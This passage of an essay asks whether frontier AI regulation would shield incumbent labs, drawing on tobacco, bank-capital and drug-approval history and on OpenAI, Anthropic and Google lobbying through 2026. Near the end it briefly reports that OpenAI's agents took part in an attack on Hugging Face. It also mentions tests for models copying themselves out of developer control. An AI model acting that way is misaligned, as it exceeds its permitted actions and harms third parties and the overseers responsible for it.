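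The EU's code of practice exempts open models from its transparency chapter unless they pose a systemic risk, according to the European think tank interface. But an open developer loses that exemption once it is close enough to the frontier to compete with the leading labs.

### Which rules the objection hits hardest

| Rule | Main cost to an entrant | Can government stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
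| Disclosure | Staff time for reports | No |
| Evaluation duties | Skilled testers, and weeks or months of testing | Only if the law bars models that fail |
| Deployment licence | Waiting with a finished model, and possibly no open release | Yes, after the developer has paid for training |
| Development licence | Waiting before training, and security demands | Yes, before training starts |

Disclosure, which makes up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, is the hardest requirement to describe as a barrier to new developers. Some disclosure rules still require developers to keep permanent staff. New York, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, and a small company would find the shorter deadline harder to meet during a holiday. But this is an inconvenience for a firm that has just trained a frontier model.

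Evaluation duties cost more, mainly because few people can do the work well. A new developer would have to recruit these people from its rivals or hire a third-party evaluator. If the law specifies the tests in advance, the developer at least knows what it must do and can run many of the tests during training.

The objection becomes serious with a deployment licence, because a developer applies after it has already spent the money to build its model, and an official can then delay the release or refuse it.

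A development licence spares the developer that loss, because any refusal comes before it pays for the large training run. But it can harm competition more. A challenger that is not allowed to train a frontier model cannot learn from its mistakes or show investors what it can build. While it waits, it may be paying for chips it has no other use for, whereas a leading lab in the same position can use its chips to serve customers.

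A size threshold cannot solve this problem for a new developer building frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing development because of dangers such as model theft. Those dangers depend on what a model can do, not on who trained it, so exempting newcomers with equally capable models would defeat the purpose of the licence.

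## Incumbents that backed regulation in tobacco, banking and pharmaceuticals

Compliance costs alone would probably not keep a well-funded company from developing frontier AI, but a regulator that can delay or refuse a model might. Tobacco companies, banks and drug makers have dealt with such regulators for decades. Established firms in these industries did not always ask for the rules that helped them, and some of those rules also protected the public.

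### Philip Morris and the FDA

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, joined four competitors in suing the agency, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given it that power. Philip Morris then began campaigning for Congress to give the FDA authority over tobacco.

*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) examines this change of course using company papers released under a 1998 legal settlement. Most of the roughly 3,000 relevant documents dated from 2000 and 2001. Philip Morris mainly wanted to repair its public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. In a poll it commissioned in March 2001, 50% of adults viewed the company unfavourably, but only 35% did after learning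 that it supported FDA regulation. Executives also hoped for better treatment in court. They considered some regulation inevitable, and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one.

McDaniel and Malone do not report a plan to keep rivals out, which is some evidence against the theory of entry-barrier capture. But one of their search terms was "societal alignment", the company's name for its effort to look responsible, so the search was likely to find documents about its image. The archive also held few of the company's documents from 2003 and none from 2004.

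Philip Morris went further than the lab staff who co-wrote a 2023 paper proposing AI regulation. Its law firm drafted model bills, and its lobbyists gave members of Congress wording to use. Its public relations firm seems to have prepared talking points and an op-ed for the sponsor of one bill, although an executive told the *Washington Post* that the company did not back that bill. A company lawyer told a representative that it was "actually a good thing" for other tobacco companies to oppose the effort, because their opposition would make it look less like a favour to the industry.

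The company also wanted to take part in the scientific work. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* quotes a 1999 internal presentation that called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled questions, such as how to measure whether a product reduced harm.

The two bills that Philip Morris favoured in 2001 failed. In 2004 it endorsed a different bill, which the leading health charities also supported. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), similar legislation passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, and a version became law in June 2009 as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The final text differed greatly from what the company had originally wanted.

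| Issue | What Philip Morris sought around 2001 | The 2009 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Colour pictures, on half of the front and back |
| "Light" and similar labels | Keep them | Banned |
| Products sold as less harmful | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | Judge them by the effect on the whole population |
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | The FDA may lower it, but not to zero |
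| States' own warning labels | Keep the federal ban on them | Ban kept |

(The warnings did less than the table suggests, because court challenges kept the pictures off American packs for more than a decade.)

UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation enhance its image* (2005) quotes Malone as urging caution about "any FDA bill that is palatable to the world’s largest tobacco company". The company's support is a good reason to read a bill closely, but legislators could not have judged a bill by that support alone, because Philip Morris backed weak bills in 2001 and a considerably stronger one later.

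### Who gained from the Tobacco Control Act

The Act helped incumbents most clearly through its treatment of existing products. FDA guidance defines a "grandfathered" product as one on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007, other than in test markets alone, and exempts it from review. The Marlboro cigarettes sold on that date could therefore stay on the market without a review of their effect on public health. A later product needed either the FDA's permission or a finding that it was "substantially equivalent" to an older one. However, *21 U.S.C. § 387j Application For Review of Certain Tobacco Products* let makers keep selling products launched between February 2007 and March 2011 if they filed a report in time, unless the FDA decided that the products were not equivalent.

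The bill's limits on advertising and new products would make it harder for any company to change its share of the market. Investor's Business Daily reported that Philip Morris had about 51% of the American market and R.J. Reynolds, which makes Camel, about 28%. Some people called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". A tobacco analyst quoted by Oneindia (2007) said smaller companies didn't want "the clock to stop" while Camel had 10% of the market. A Reynolds spokesman told Convenience Store News, in *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, that it was the most anti-competitive bill Congress had passed in decades.

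On the other side, more than 1,000 health and faith groups supported the bill, according to the Congressional Record (2009). The case is a very close match for Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. The bill also created a special category for small manufacturers, who would get FDA help with compliance.

The feared cigarette monopoly did not develop. Philip Morris's share had fallen to about 47% by 2023, and Reynolds, which had complained about concentration, bought its competitor Lorillard in 2015. The industry was already concentrated before the Act. *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?* reports that three companies had a combined share of over 90% by 2004, and *Mapping of US tobacco industry* reports that the top five had 95% in 2022. Because the two figures cover different numbers of companies, they show little more than that a few large firms continued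 to hold most of the market.

The Act held back newcomers much more in e-cigarettes, which its drafters had hardly considered. The FDA extended the rules to e-cigarettes in 2016. Almost none had been on sale in February 2007, so their makers now needed permission to sell them. Marlboro cigarettes needed no such permission, although most researchers consider them more dangerous. Within about a year of a September 2020 application deadline, the FDA had refused more than 900,000 flavoured products, many from small companies. The first e-cigarette it authorised, in October 2021, came from R.J. Reynolds. Meanwhile, American shops went on selling large numbers of unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes, many made in China.

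Small firms that applied and were refused had to stop selling, while others ignored the law. Critics of AI licensing needed an example of both effects together, because they argued that people would evade a licence and that it would shut out competitors.

A licensing law that exempted AI models already on sale would create the same kind of advantage, though probably a shorter one. Cigarette brands can last a century, but the best open-weight models now trail the leading closed ones by months, so an exempted model would soon be out of date. Its developer would have to apply for a licence for its next model, like any other developer.

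The best evidence on how the Act affected the public concerns its ban on flavoured cigarettes, which exempted menthol, the most popular flavour. *Influence of the Flavored Cigarette Ban on Adolescent Tobacco Use* (Courtemanche, Palmer and Pesko, 2017) estimated the ban's effects using surveys of young people from 1999 to 2013. Cigarette use fell by 17%, according to a later review, *The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban*. But young smokers partly switched to products that remained legal, and their use of menthol cigarettes rose by 45%, cigars by 34% and pipes by 55%. The probability that a young person used any tobacco fell by 6%.

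Partnership to End Addiction's *Ban of Flavored Cigarettes Resulted in Large Drop in Teen Smoking* summarises a later study by George Mason University researchers, which found larger declines in smoking of 43% at ages 12 to 17 and 27% at ages 18 to 25. Smoking among young people was already falling, so the estimated effect depends on how researchers separate the ban from the trend. Older adults showed no similar drop, which is some reason to credit the ban. Neither study measures the effect of the Act as a whole.

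Advertising bans are a clearer case of a public health rule that also helps incumbents. Health advocates want them because advertising attracts new smokers, but a new brand needs advertising more than Marlboro does. Mirza (2019), in *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry*, compared countries that adopted bans between 2001 and 2017 with countries that did not. She measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal firms. A ban raised the index by 0.06, about 13% of its average of 0.44. Comprehensive bans had a stronger effect, while limited ones had little or none.

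A health minister could accept that result and still ban advertising, because more competition among cigarette makers would mean cheaper cigarettes and more smokers. Frontier AI products are useful, so a loss of competition hurts the public in a way that it did not in tobacco, and a licensing law would have to prevent enough additional harm to make up for that loss.

### Banks that estimated their own risks

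A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses first. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international minimums for it. Under the committee's first agreement, in 1988, a bank sorted its assets into broad categories and held capital equal to a fixed percentage of each. A loan to a financially weak company required as much capital as a loan to a strong one, which penalised safe lending.

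Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve each model first.

Large banks wanted this method, but scholars disagree about how much they shaped the agreement. The political scientist Ranjit Lall argued in 2012 that the biggest international banks reached the Basel Committee early, through their lobby group, and got the rules they wanted. Kevin Young found that same year that the banks had plenty of access to the Committee but that it often rejected their requests. Supervisors also had their own reason to want a change, because the flat charges distorted lending.

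The results are better documented. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examined individual loans in Germany, where banks moved their loan portfolios to the new method one at a time. A company could therefore have one loan from a bank that had already moved the relevant portfolio and another from a bank still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the first could reduce the capital it had to hold by giving a low estimate.

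For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected required capital were 22 to 29% lower than estimates that did not. This cut the required capital for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5%, so a bank that should have held €4 million against a loan would have held between €3.3 million and €3.5 million.

The banks seem to have known that the loans were riskier than they reported. They charged at least as much interest on them as on comparable loans under the old method, and interest rates predicted defaults better than the official estimates did. The underestimates were largest where a bank had most to gain, for example if it was short of capital. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, Behn and colleagues calculated that the capital requirement for these loans should have been €34.7 billion higher, a rise of 76% from about €46 billion to about €80 billion.

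When a bank moved an existing borrower to the new method, its estimate for that borrower did not change significantly, so this was subtler than falsifying numbers. The errors were worst for loans made after the reform, which suggests that the models became worse at measuring risk once they determined capital requirements. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable when people have a reason to aim for it.

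Only the largest banks adopted the new method, because it required an expensive risk-management system. Their lending grew by about 9% relative to that of banks that kept the old method. Basel II therefore helped large incumbents by lowering their capital requirements rather than by keeping competitors out. If the government had paid for every small bank to install the same models, competition would have been fairer, but even more banks would have been short of capital. A rule that relies on companies to measure their own risk can therefore fail to protect the public even in a market that is open to newcomers.

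Behn and colleagues do not claim that the reform did more harm than good, since extra lending may have had benefits that they did not weigh. They could detect the problem because companies go bankrupt every year, so researchers can compare the banks' estimates with actual bankruptcies. Researchers have much less to compare with a lab's own dangerous-capability evaluations, which mostly concern disasters that have never happened.

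### Why Americans stopped founding banks

Opening a bank in the United States requires a charter from a state or federal regulator, which makes banking one of the closest parallels to a licence to develop frontier AI. Founders must satisfy officials about their business plan, managers and capital before taking deposits.

Americans founded about 100 banks a year from 1990 until the financial crisis, but only about three a year after 2010. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a long and demanding set of financial rules, in July 2010, and critics of regulation concluded that it had closed the industry to newcomers.

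Large banks had fought much of the Act, but some came to see an advantage in it. In 2015 Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, told investors that regulation and technology had raised barriers to entry higher than at any other time in modern history. A company can profit from an entry barrier it opposed, so the profit does not show who asked for the law.

Dodd-Frank may not have caused most of the collapse in new bank charters. In 2014, Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, used data back to 1976 on how new charters responded to economic conditions to estimate how many banks people would have founded after the crisis had the rules stayed the same. They concluded that at least 75% of the decline would have happened anyway. A bank earns the difference between what it pays depositors and what it charges borrowers, which shrinks when interest rates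 are close to zero, and a new bank has little other income.

Others at the Federal Reserve were less sure. Roisin McCord and Edward Simpson Prescott pointed out that earlier downturns had not stopped people from founding banks. Regulators had also become stricter before Dodd-Frank. In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation extended its period of closer supervision for new banks from three years to seven, a change it reversed in 2016. Low interest rates cannot be the whole explanation, because new charters stayed far below 100 a year even after rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023.

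Economists with nearly 40 years of records struggle to separate the effects of regulation from other causes, so a quick answer about AI is unlikely. If Congress licensed frontier developers and new ones stopped appearing, critics would blame the licence and the labs would blame the price of chips. There would be even less data to settle the dispute, because there has never been a period in which 100 companies a year entered the frontier.

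### Drug approval since 1962

American drug makers have had to show the FDA that a new medicine is safe since 1938. In 1962 Congress also required proof that it works. The large manufacturers did not ask for this. The law grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's investigation of drug prices, and it passed after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. (The FDA had not approved thalidomide, so the safety rule already in force had kept it off the American market.)

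In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known case against the efficacy requirement. He found that the annual number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a new active ingredient, fell from roughly 40 before the law to about 16 after it. He predicted from the size of the market that the number would have stayed near 40 without the law. He also found little sign that the law had reduced the share of new drugs that did not work. He put the net cost to consumers at the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on their drug spending.

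Critics objected that a count treats a cure and a slightly altered antihistamine as equals, so losing more than half of all new drugs need not mean losing half their value. They also pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too. When Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain in 1978, they found that research had become less productive in both countries, but considerably more so in the United States. Regulation was therefore responsible for only part of the decline.

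Peltzman's estimate of the benefit is the weaker part. He judged how good drugs were largely by what doctors kept prescribing, assuming they would learn which ones failed. But an individual doctor sees too few patients to tell a useless drug from one that helps a third of them. When the FDA had experts review about 3,400 drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, it eventually judged more than 1,000 ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing many of them for years.

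Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) is more relevant to the entry-barrier argument because it compares the law's effects on small and large firms. The smallest firms suffered devastating losses in research productivity, while large firms suffered moderate ones. Because so many small competitors fell behind, the large firms gained more in sales than they lost in research. This is the effect that Salop and Scheffman's theory describes, although the large firms hadn't sought the law.

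Thomas's finding also differs from estimates of what AI disclosure laws would cost, because drug companies must pay for clinical trials, which cost far more than paperwork. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the expense of drug approval comes from the experiments that precede the agency's decision, not the decision itself. The burden of AI regulation would look small if a regulator required only the tests that labs run today, but smaller developers might fare as badly as small drug companies did if it required evidence as extensive as a clinical trial.

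The drug industry openly supported regulation later, when it began paying fees to the FDA. By the early 1990s companies were waiting more than two years for many decisions, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge them for reviewing their applications in return for meeting deadlines. The fee started at $100,000 and now exceeds $4 million for a full application, though the FDA can waive it for a small company's first. Review times fell by about half over the decade, which helped both patients and shareholders.

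The arrangement comes up for renewal every five years, and the FDA negotiates the fees and deadlines with the industry before Congress votes. Critics say this makes the agency answerable to the companies it judges. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, which is consistent with officials rushing. FDA staff disputed the data. If the critics are right, the danger is lax approval, which would be corrosive capture. The same system also requires trials that keep small firms out.

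### How an honest regulator can favour early entrants

Large companies and early entrants tend to get their drugs approved faster than others. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) showed that an honest regulator could produce the same pattern, so faster approval alone doesn't show that these companies have influence with the FDA.

In his model, an agency has to decide when to approve a drug as evidence about it accumulates. If it approves too early, it may release a harmful drug and lose its reputation, which it can't easily win back. If it waits, patients go untreated and complain. The agency approves the drug once its estimate of the drug's value is high enough that further evidence is no longer worth the delay.

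Suppose a disease has no treatment and a new drug would help 40,000 people (these figures are invented). Each month of delay leaves all of them without relief, and their families will call their members of Congress. A second company then applies with an equally good drug, but it would help only 10,000 people whom the first does not. A bad approval poses about the same risk to the agency's reputation, but delay now leaves only a quarter as many people without relief. The agency will therefore demand more evidence before approving the second drug, even if nobody has lobbied it and it has no preference between the companies.

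An agency that has handled 30 applications from a company knows how far to trust its data, and may need less time for the next one. In 2010 Carpenter and colleagues used the FDA's records to test the prediction that earlier entrants to a market get quicker reviews, and found that they did.

If an AI licensing board approved a leading lab's models in a month and made a challenger wait for six, the difference alone would not show that the lab had captured the board. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, it would be capture only if the lab's influence had caused the difference. The challenger would be just as far behind whatever the cause. A deadline for every applicant might help, but replacing the board's members with more upright people would not, because they would face the same incentives.

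The model fits AI imperfectly. Drugs compete to treat particular diseases, so it is fairly clear when patients already have an alternative. A general-purpose AI model, however, has thousands of uses and may be the first to do well at some of them. An AI regulator might also find a challenger's model easier to judge after examining a similar one, which would speed up later entrants.

### Would drug-style approval work for frontier AI?

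In their 2024 paper on an FDA for AI, Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as the government's power to require a company to test its product, combined with the power to decide from the results whether the company may go ahead. They argue that each power strengthens the other, because companies test more thoroughly when a decision depends on it, and officials learn to write better testing rules when they have to make that decision.

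Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so a firm that deceives the FDA about one drug puts approval of its later drugs at risk. Frontier labs replace their models even faster than drug companies replace their drugs, which would give a licensing board considerable power over them. A start-up with one model and little money would have less to lose by deceiving the board.

Much else about the FDA's work depends on conditions that AI lacks. A molecule stays the same after approval, but users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear how much it has to change before it counts as a new product. A failed drug does no harm on the shelf, whereas thieves could steal an unreleased model and use it. Trials on thousands of patients let statisticians estimate the probability of a known risk such as liver damage, but nobody has comparable data on an AI catastrophe.

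Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with regulators' stress tests of financial institutions. Both can cover only scenarios that somebody has thought of. None of the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 crisis assumed a large enough fall in house prices. Even a regulator with ample staff and data can test for the wrong thing. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds of figures to them every quarter.

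Following up on drugs after approval is difficult too. One cited study found that the makers of drugs approved in 2008 had promised 85 further studies and had completed 26 of them five years later.

Carpenter and Ezell suspect, though they don't claim to have proved it, that approval regulation may work only in an industry with a small number of large firms. An agency can supervise drug makers partly because there are few enough to keep track of. If many small developers could train frontier models, officials might not even know which models existed. This bears on the dispute over capture because critics worry that licensing would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, while on this view licensing may work only if that is already the case. If so, a government that broke up the leading labs would also make its own licences harder to enforce.

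Monitoring chips and data centres might let a regulator find developers it didn't already know about, since large training runs are hard to hide from whoever supplies the computing power. This would stop working if algorithms improved so much that a dangerous model no longer needed a large data centre.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI. The FDA began in 1906 with powers only to inspect drugs and remove them after they went on sale, and the efficacy requirement came more than half a century and several scandals later. Reporting duties for AI could help a regulator learn how to define a model and which tests are informative before it gains the power to reject models. Other countries would not necessarily undercut it, since Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States but moved towards the American standard. Carpenter and Ezell see one serious flaw in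 regulating AI gradually, which is that drug regulators could learn from disasters because societies recovered from them, but societies might not recover from the worst AI disasters.

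## What the labs lobbied for after 2023

The labs' lobbying is a better test of the capture theories than the 2023 papers, because a company responding to a specific bill has to decide what it wants changed. If the labs wanted to keep competitors out, they would probably have kept asking for licensing requirements. If they wanted weak rules, they would probably have praised regulation in general while opposing particular bills. If they were sincerely worried about dangerous AI, they would probably have supported binding rules that hurt their business, for example by delaying a release or exposing them to lawsuits.

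It matters how much a lab gives up by supporting a law, because it gives up almost nothing when the law copies what it already does. The labs also changed their positions over these years, so different accounts may fit the same company in 2024 and 2026.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023, Altman proposed a three-part plan to a Senate subcommittee. A new agency would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. Government would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the companies. The plan was similar to the one that Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked for Altman, published seven weeks later.

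Eight days after the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. He withdrew the threat within two days.

OpenAI had in fact lobbied on the Act before he ever asked Congress for a licence. In June 2023 the magazine *TIME* published a white paper that the company had sent to EU officials the previous September. OpenAI argued there that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. On that view, most duties would fall on a business that used the model for hiring or medicine. Its own employees argued nearly the reverse ten months later, when they wrote that rules about particular uses leave a gap for general-purpose models. (OpenAI told *TIME* that it supported the separate duties for foundation models that the European Parliament later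 added.)

The first American test was California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, but not to obtain a licence. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. Kwon argued that rules for frontier AI belonged with the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever its offices were.

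Fifteen months after Altman asked for licences, his company opposed a bill with much weaker requirements. This is hard to reconcile with the view that labs support regulation to keep out competitors, though a preference for federal rules could explain the opposition.

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership in which labs would share information with the federal government and receive relief from state bills in return. OpenAI counted 781 such bills so far that year. The proposal makes it harder to accept the explanation that the company wanted uniform binding rules, because it would then have asked for a federal law to replace the state ones.

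When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for America to adopt a "heavy-handed" European-style process of prior approval. Altman said it would be disastrous. The question was loaded, and his answer is consistent with favouring a lighter licensing scheme, but he did not defend the agency he had proposed two years earlier. He also complained about the difficulty of complying with 50 different sets of state rules.

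That August OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the legislation that became SB 53. It asked California to treat a lab as compliant if the lab had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. A lab could therefore have satisfied a binding state law by signing a voluntary federal agreement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the letter's passage on compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

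OpenAI, a market leader, was using the critics' own argument about entry barriers to argue for fewer rules. It may have believed the argument, but the bill was aimed at developers of the very largest models, which few start-ups train.

OpenAI's conduct from August 2024 to the end of 2025 fits corrosive capture much better than either alternative. The administration that took office in January 2025 disliked regulation, which probably affected how OpenAI phrased its requests, but the company had already opposed SB 1047 while Joe Biden was president.

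### What happened to the lab co-authors

Most of the OpenAI staff who worked on the 2023 papers had left by the time the company asked for relief from state law. Hadfield's advisory role ended in 2023. Leung left late that year for the British government's AI safety institute, where she became chief technology officer. O'Keefe moved in 2024 to the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Brundage resigned in October 2024, two months after the letter against SB 1047, and wrote that he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased. He later founded AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of frontier labs.

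Daniel Kokotajlo and Leung were the two OpenAI employees who helped write the May 2023 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. After Kwon's letter, he and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote publicly that Sam Altman, their former boss, had repeatedly called for regulation and that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, urged Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it.

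It is unclear whether the authors left because the company was changing or whether their leaving made it easier for the company to change. But the departures weaken the idea that the July paper was the start of a corporate campaign for licences. OpenAI dropped the main policy that critics had accused it of wanting, and one of the authors who had left attacked it for doing so.

The other two labs kept some of their authors. Clark, who co-wrote the May paper, is still at Anthropic and often speaks for it on policy. Lewis Ho was still publishing with Google DeepMind in April 2025, but Toby Shevlane, the May paper's lead author, left the company to found a forecasting start-up.

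### Anthropic up to the summer of 2026

Amodei testified before the same Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He said new models should have to pass demanding safety tests before release, some of them run by outsiders. This requirement would work much like a deployment licence, though he did not ask for a licensing agency by name.

Anthropic first offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. Its July 2024 letter asked them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to stop the attorney general from penalising a developer before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.

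This episode gives some support to both theories. The amendments removed much of the state's power to act before a disaster, as the corrosive account predicts. But Anthropic then gave the bill lukewarm support, even though it would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits after a catastrophe, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

In June 2025 Amodei published an opinion article in the *New York Times* against a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) records that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the proposal. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September. The company had little to lose by doing so, because it already published the kind of safety framework the law requires.

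Anthropic was less enthusiastic about New York's RAISE Act. Clark wrote in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and that large fines for technical violations would endanger smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that he had written it to exclude small companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the narrower version that the governor signed in December.

In June 2026 Anthropic went well beyond transparency. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for government to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Fines would be tied to a company's global revenue and increase for repeat violations. Developers would also have to publish regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator. The duties would apply only to large developers, but a start-up with few sales would count as large if it spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

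That is the closest any of the three labs has come to Altman's 2023 request, so it is the best evidence since then for the entry-barrier account. However, the proposal would also expose Anthropic to large fines and give government a say over its releases. Anthropic also wrote that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposal. A lab that mainly wanted weak rules would have had little reason to set that condition. At least on paper, this was the position one would expect from a sincerely concerned lab.

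### Google's lower profile

Google attracts fewer accusations of regulatory capture because its executives say less about regulation. It opposed SB 1047, and in a March 2025 submission to the White House it asked for federal rules to override state laws on frontier models. In July 2025 it agreed to sign the EU's code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but warned that the AI Act could slow Europe's development of AI.

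Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, lists Google among the companies lobbying Congress to override state AI rules. Executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung met a dozen congressional aides, some of whom worked for members drafting federal legislation, on an industry-funded trip to Austin. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had ranked this kind of private contact among the main ways companies influence AI policy, though the meeting does not show that anyone changed the legislation.

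Google also works through trade associations, which makes its own view harder to isolate. One, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in 2026, but he signed it. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on his own assumptions about how much faster adoption would be.

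Nothing in this record resembles a campaign for licences. Google's lobbying fits the corrosive account, but the evidence is thinner than for OpenAI's because much of it comes from lists of who lobbied rather than records of what they asked for.

### Money

| Who paid | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future, a political group |
| Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm | $50 million | Leading the Future |
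| Anthropic | At least $40 million | Public First Action, a rival group |
| Google | Regularly over $3 million a quarter | Federal lobbying |
| Anthropic | $2.1 million, July to September 2026 | Federal lobbying |
| OpenAI | $1.5 million, July to September 2026 | Federal lobbying |

Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports the donations. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* gives the lobbying totals, based on The Verge's reading of federal filings. The quarter was a record for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic now spends more than OpenAI on lobbyists, which is relevant to any argument that treats spending as a sign of bad intent.

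The Brockmans' election donation is about 17 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in that quarter, and Anthropic's is about 19 times its own lobbying spending.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, donated to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters found that the group was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. Its first target, named in late 2025, was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. OpenAI describes the donation as personal. That is legally true, but Brockman also signs agreements with the US president on the company's behalf, so a legislator could reasonably question whether the donation or those agreements better reflect his position. The *New York Times* reported in September that Brockman and his wife had backed out of a pledge to give another $25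 million.

Public First Action opposes federal laws that override state ones. Anthropic's donation to the group is the most expensive evidence of the company's sincerity in this period, since the state laws it helped to protect also apply to Anthropic. But the donation also gains Anthropic allies in Congress, and the company may want that influence for other purposes too.

According to the filings, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. The antitrust protection is relevant to Sacks's complaint about a cartel, although sharing information about safety is a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down.

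### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, proposes building a national framework on the state laws and making CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the main federal institution for frontier safety. According to a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the centre would have to evaluate the most capable models but would not approve or block their release, and federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

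Compulsory evaluation was stricter than the voluntary partnership of 2025, but it still let companies decide whether to release a model. The licensing agency Altman proposed would have taken that decision away from them.

The order in which Congress acted would also matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that much of the plan depends on testing methods and qualified assessors that do not yet exist. Congress can override state law in one sentence, but building a testing system takes years. If Congress overrode state law first, there could be a long period with no working state or federal rules, which could benefit OpenAI even if it did not intend the gap.

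On 21 August, a month after disclosing its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wanted labs to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

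Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such duties could become a "moat" against newer companies, but also that they might be necessary. At first they would do little to hold back newer companies, because SB 53's main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. They would most likely affect Anthropic, Google and the other large developers. OpenAI had already paid for its safeguards, and any rival that had not would have to catch up, so the request fits Salop and Scheffman's theory about raising rivals' costs fairly well. It would also make sense if OpenAI was simply alarmed by what its agents had done.

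On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026) wrote for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that Congress should act before it adjourned. He called for common tests, independent assessment, cybersecurity standards and incident reporting, with duties limited to a handful of well-resourced labs. He also wrote that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

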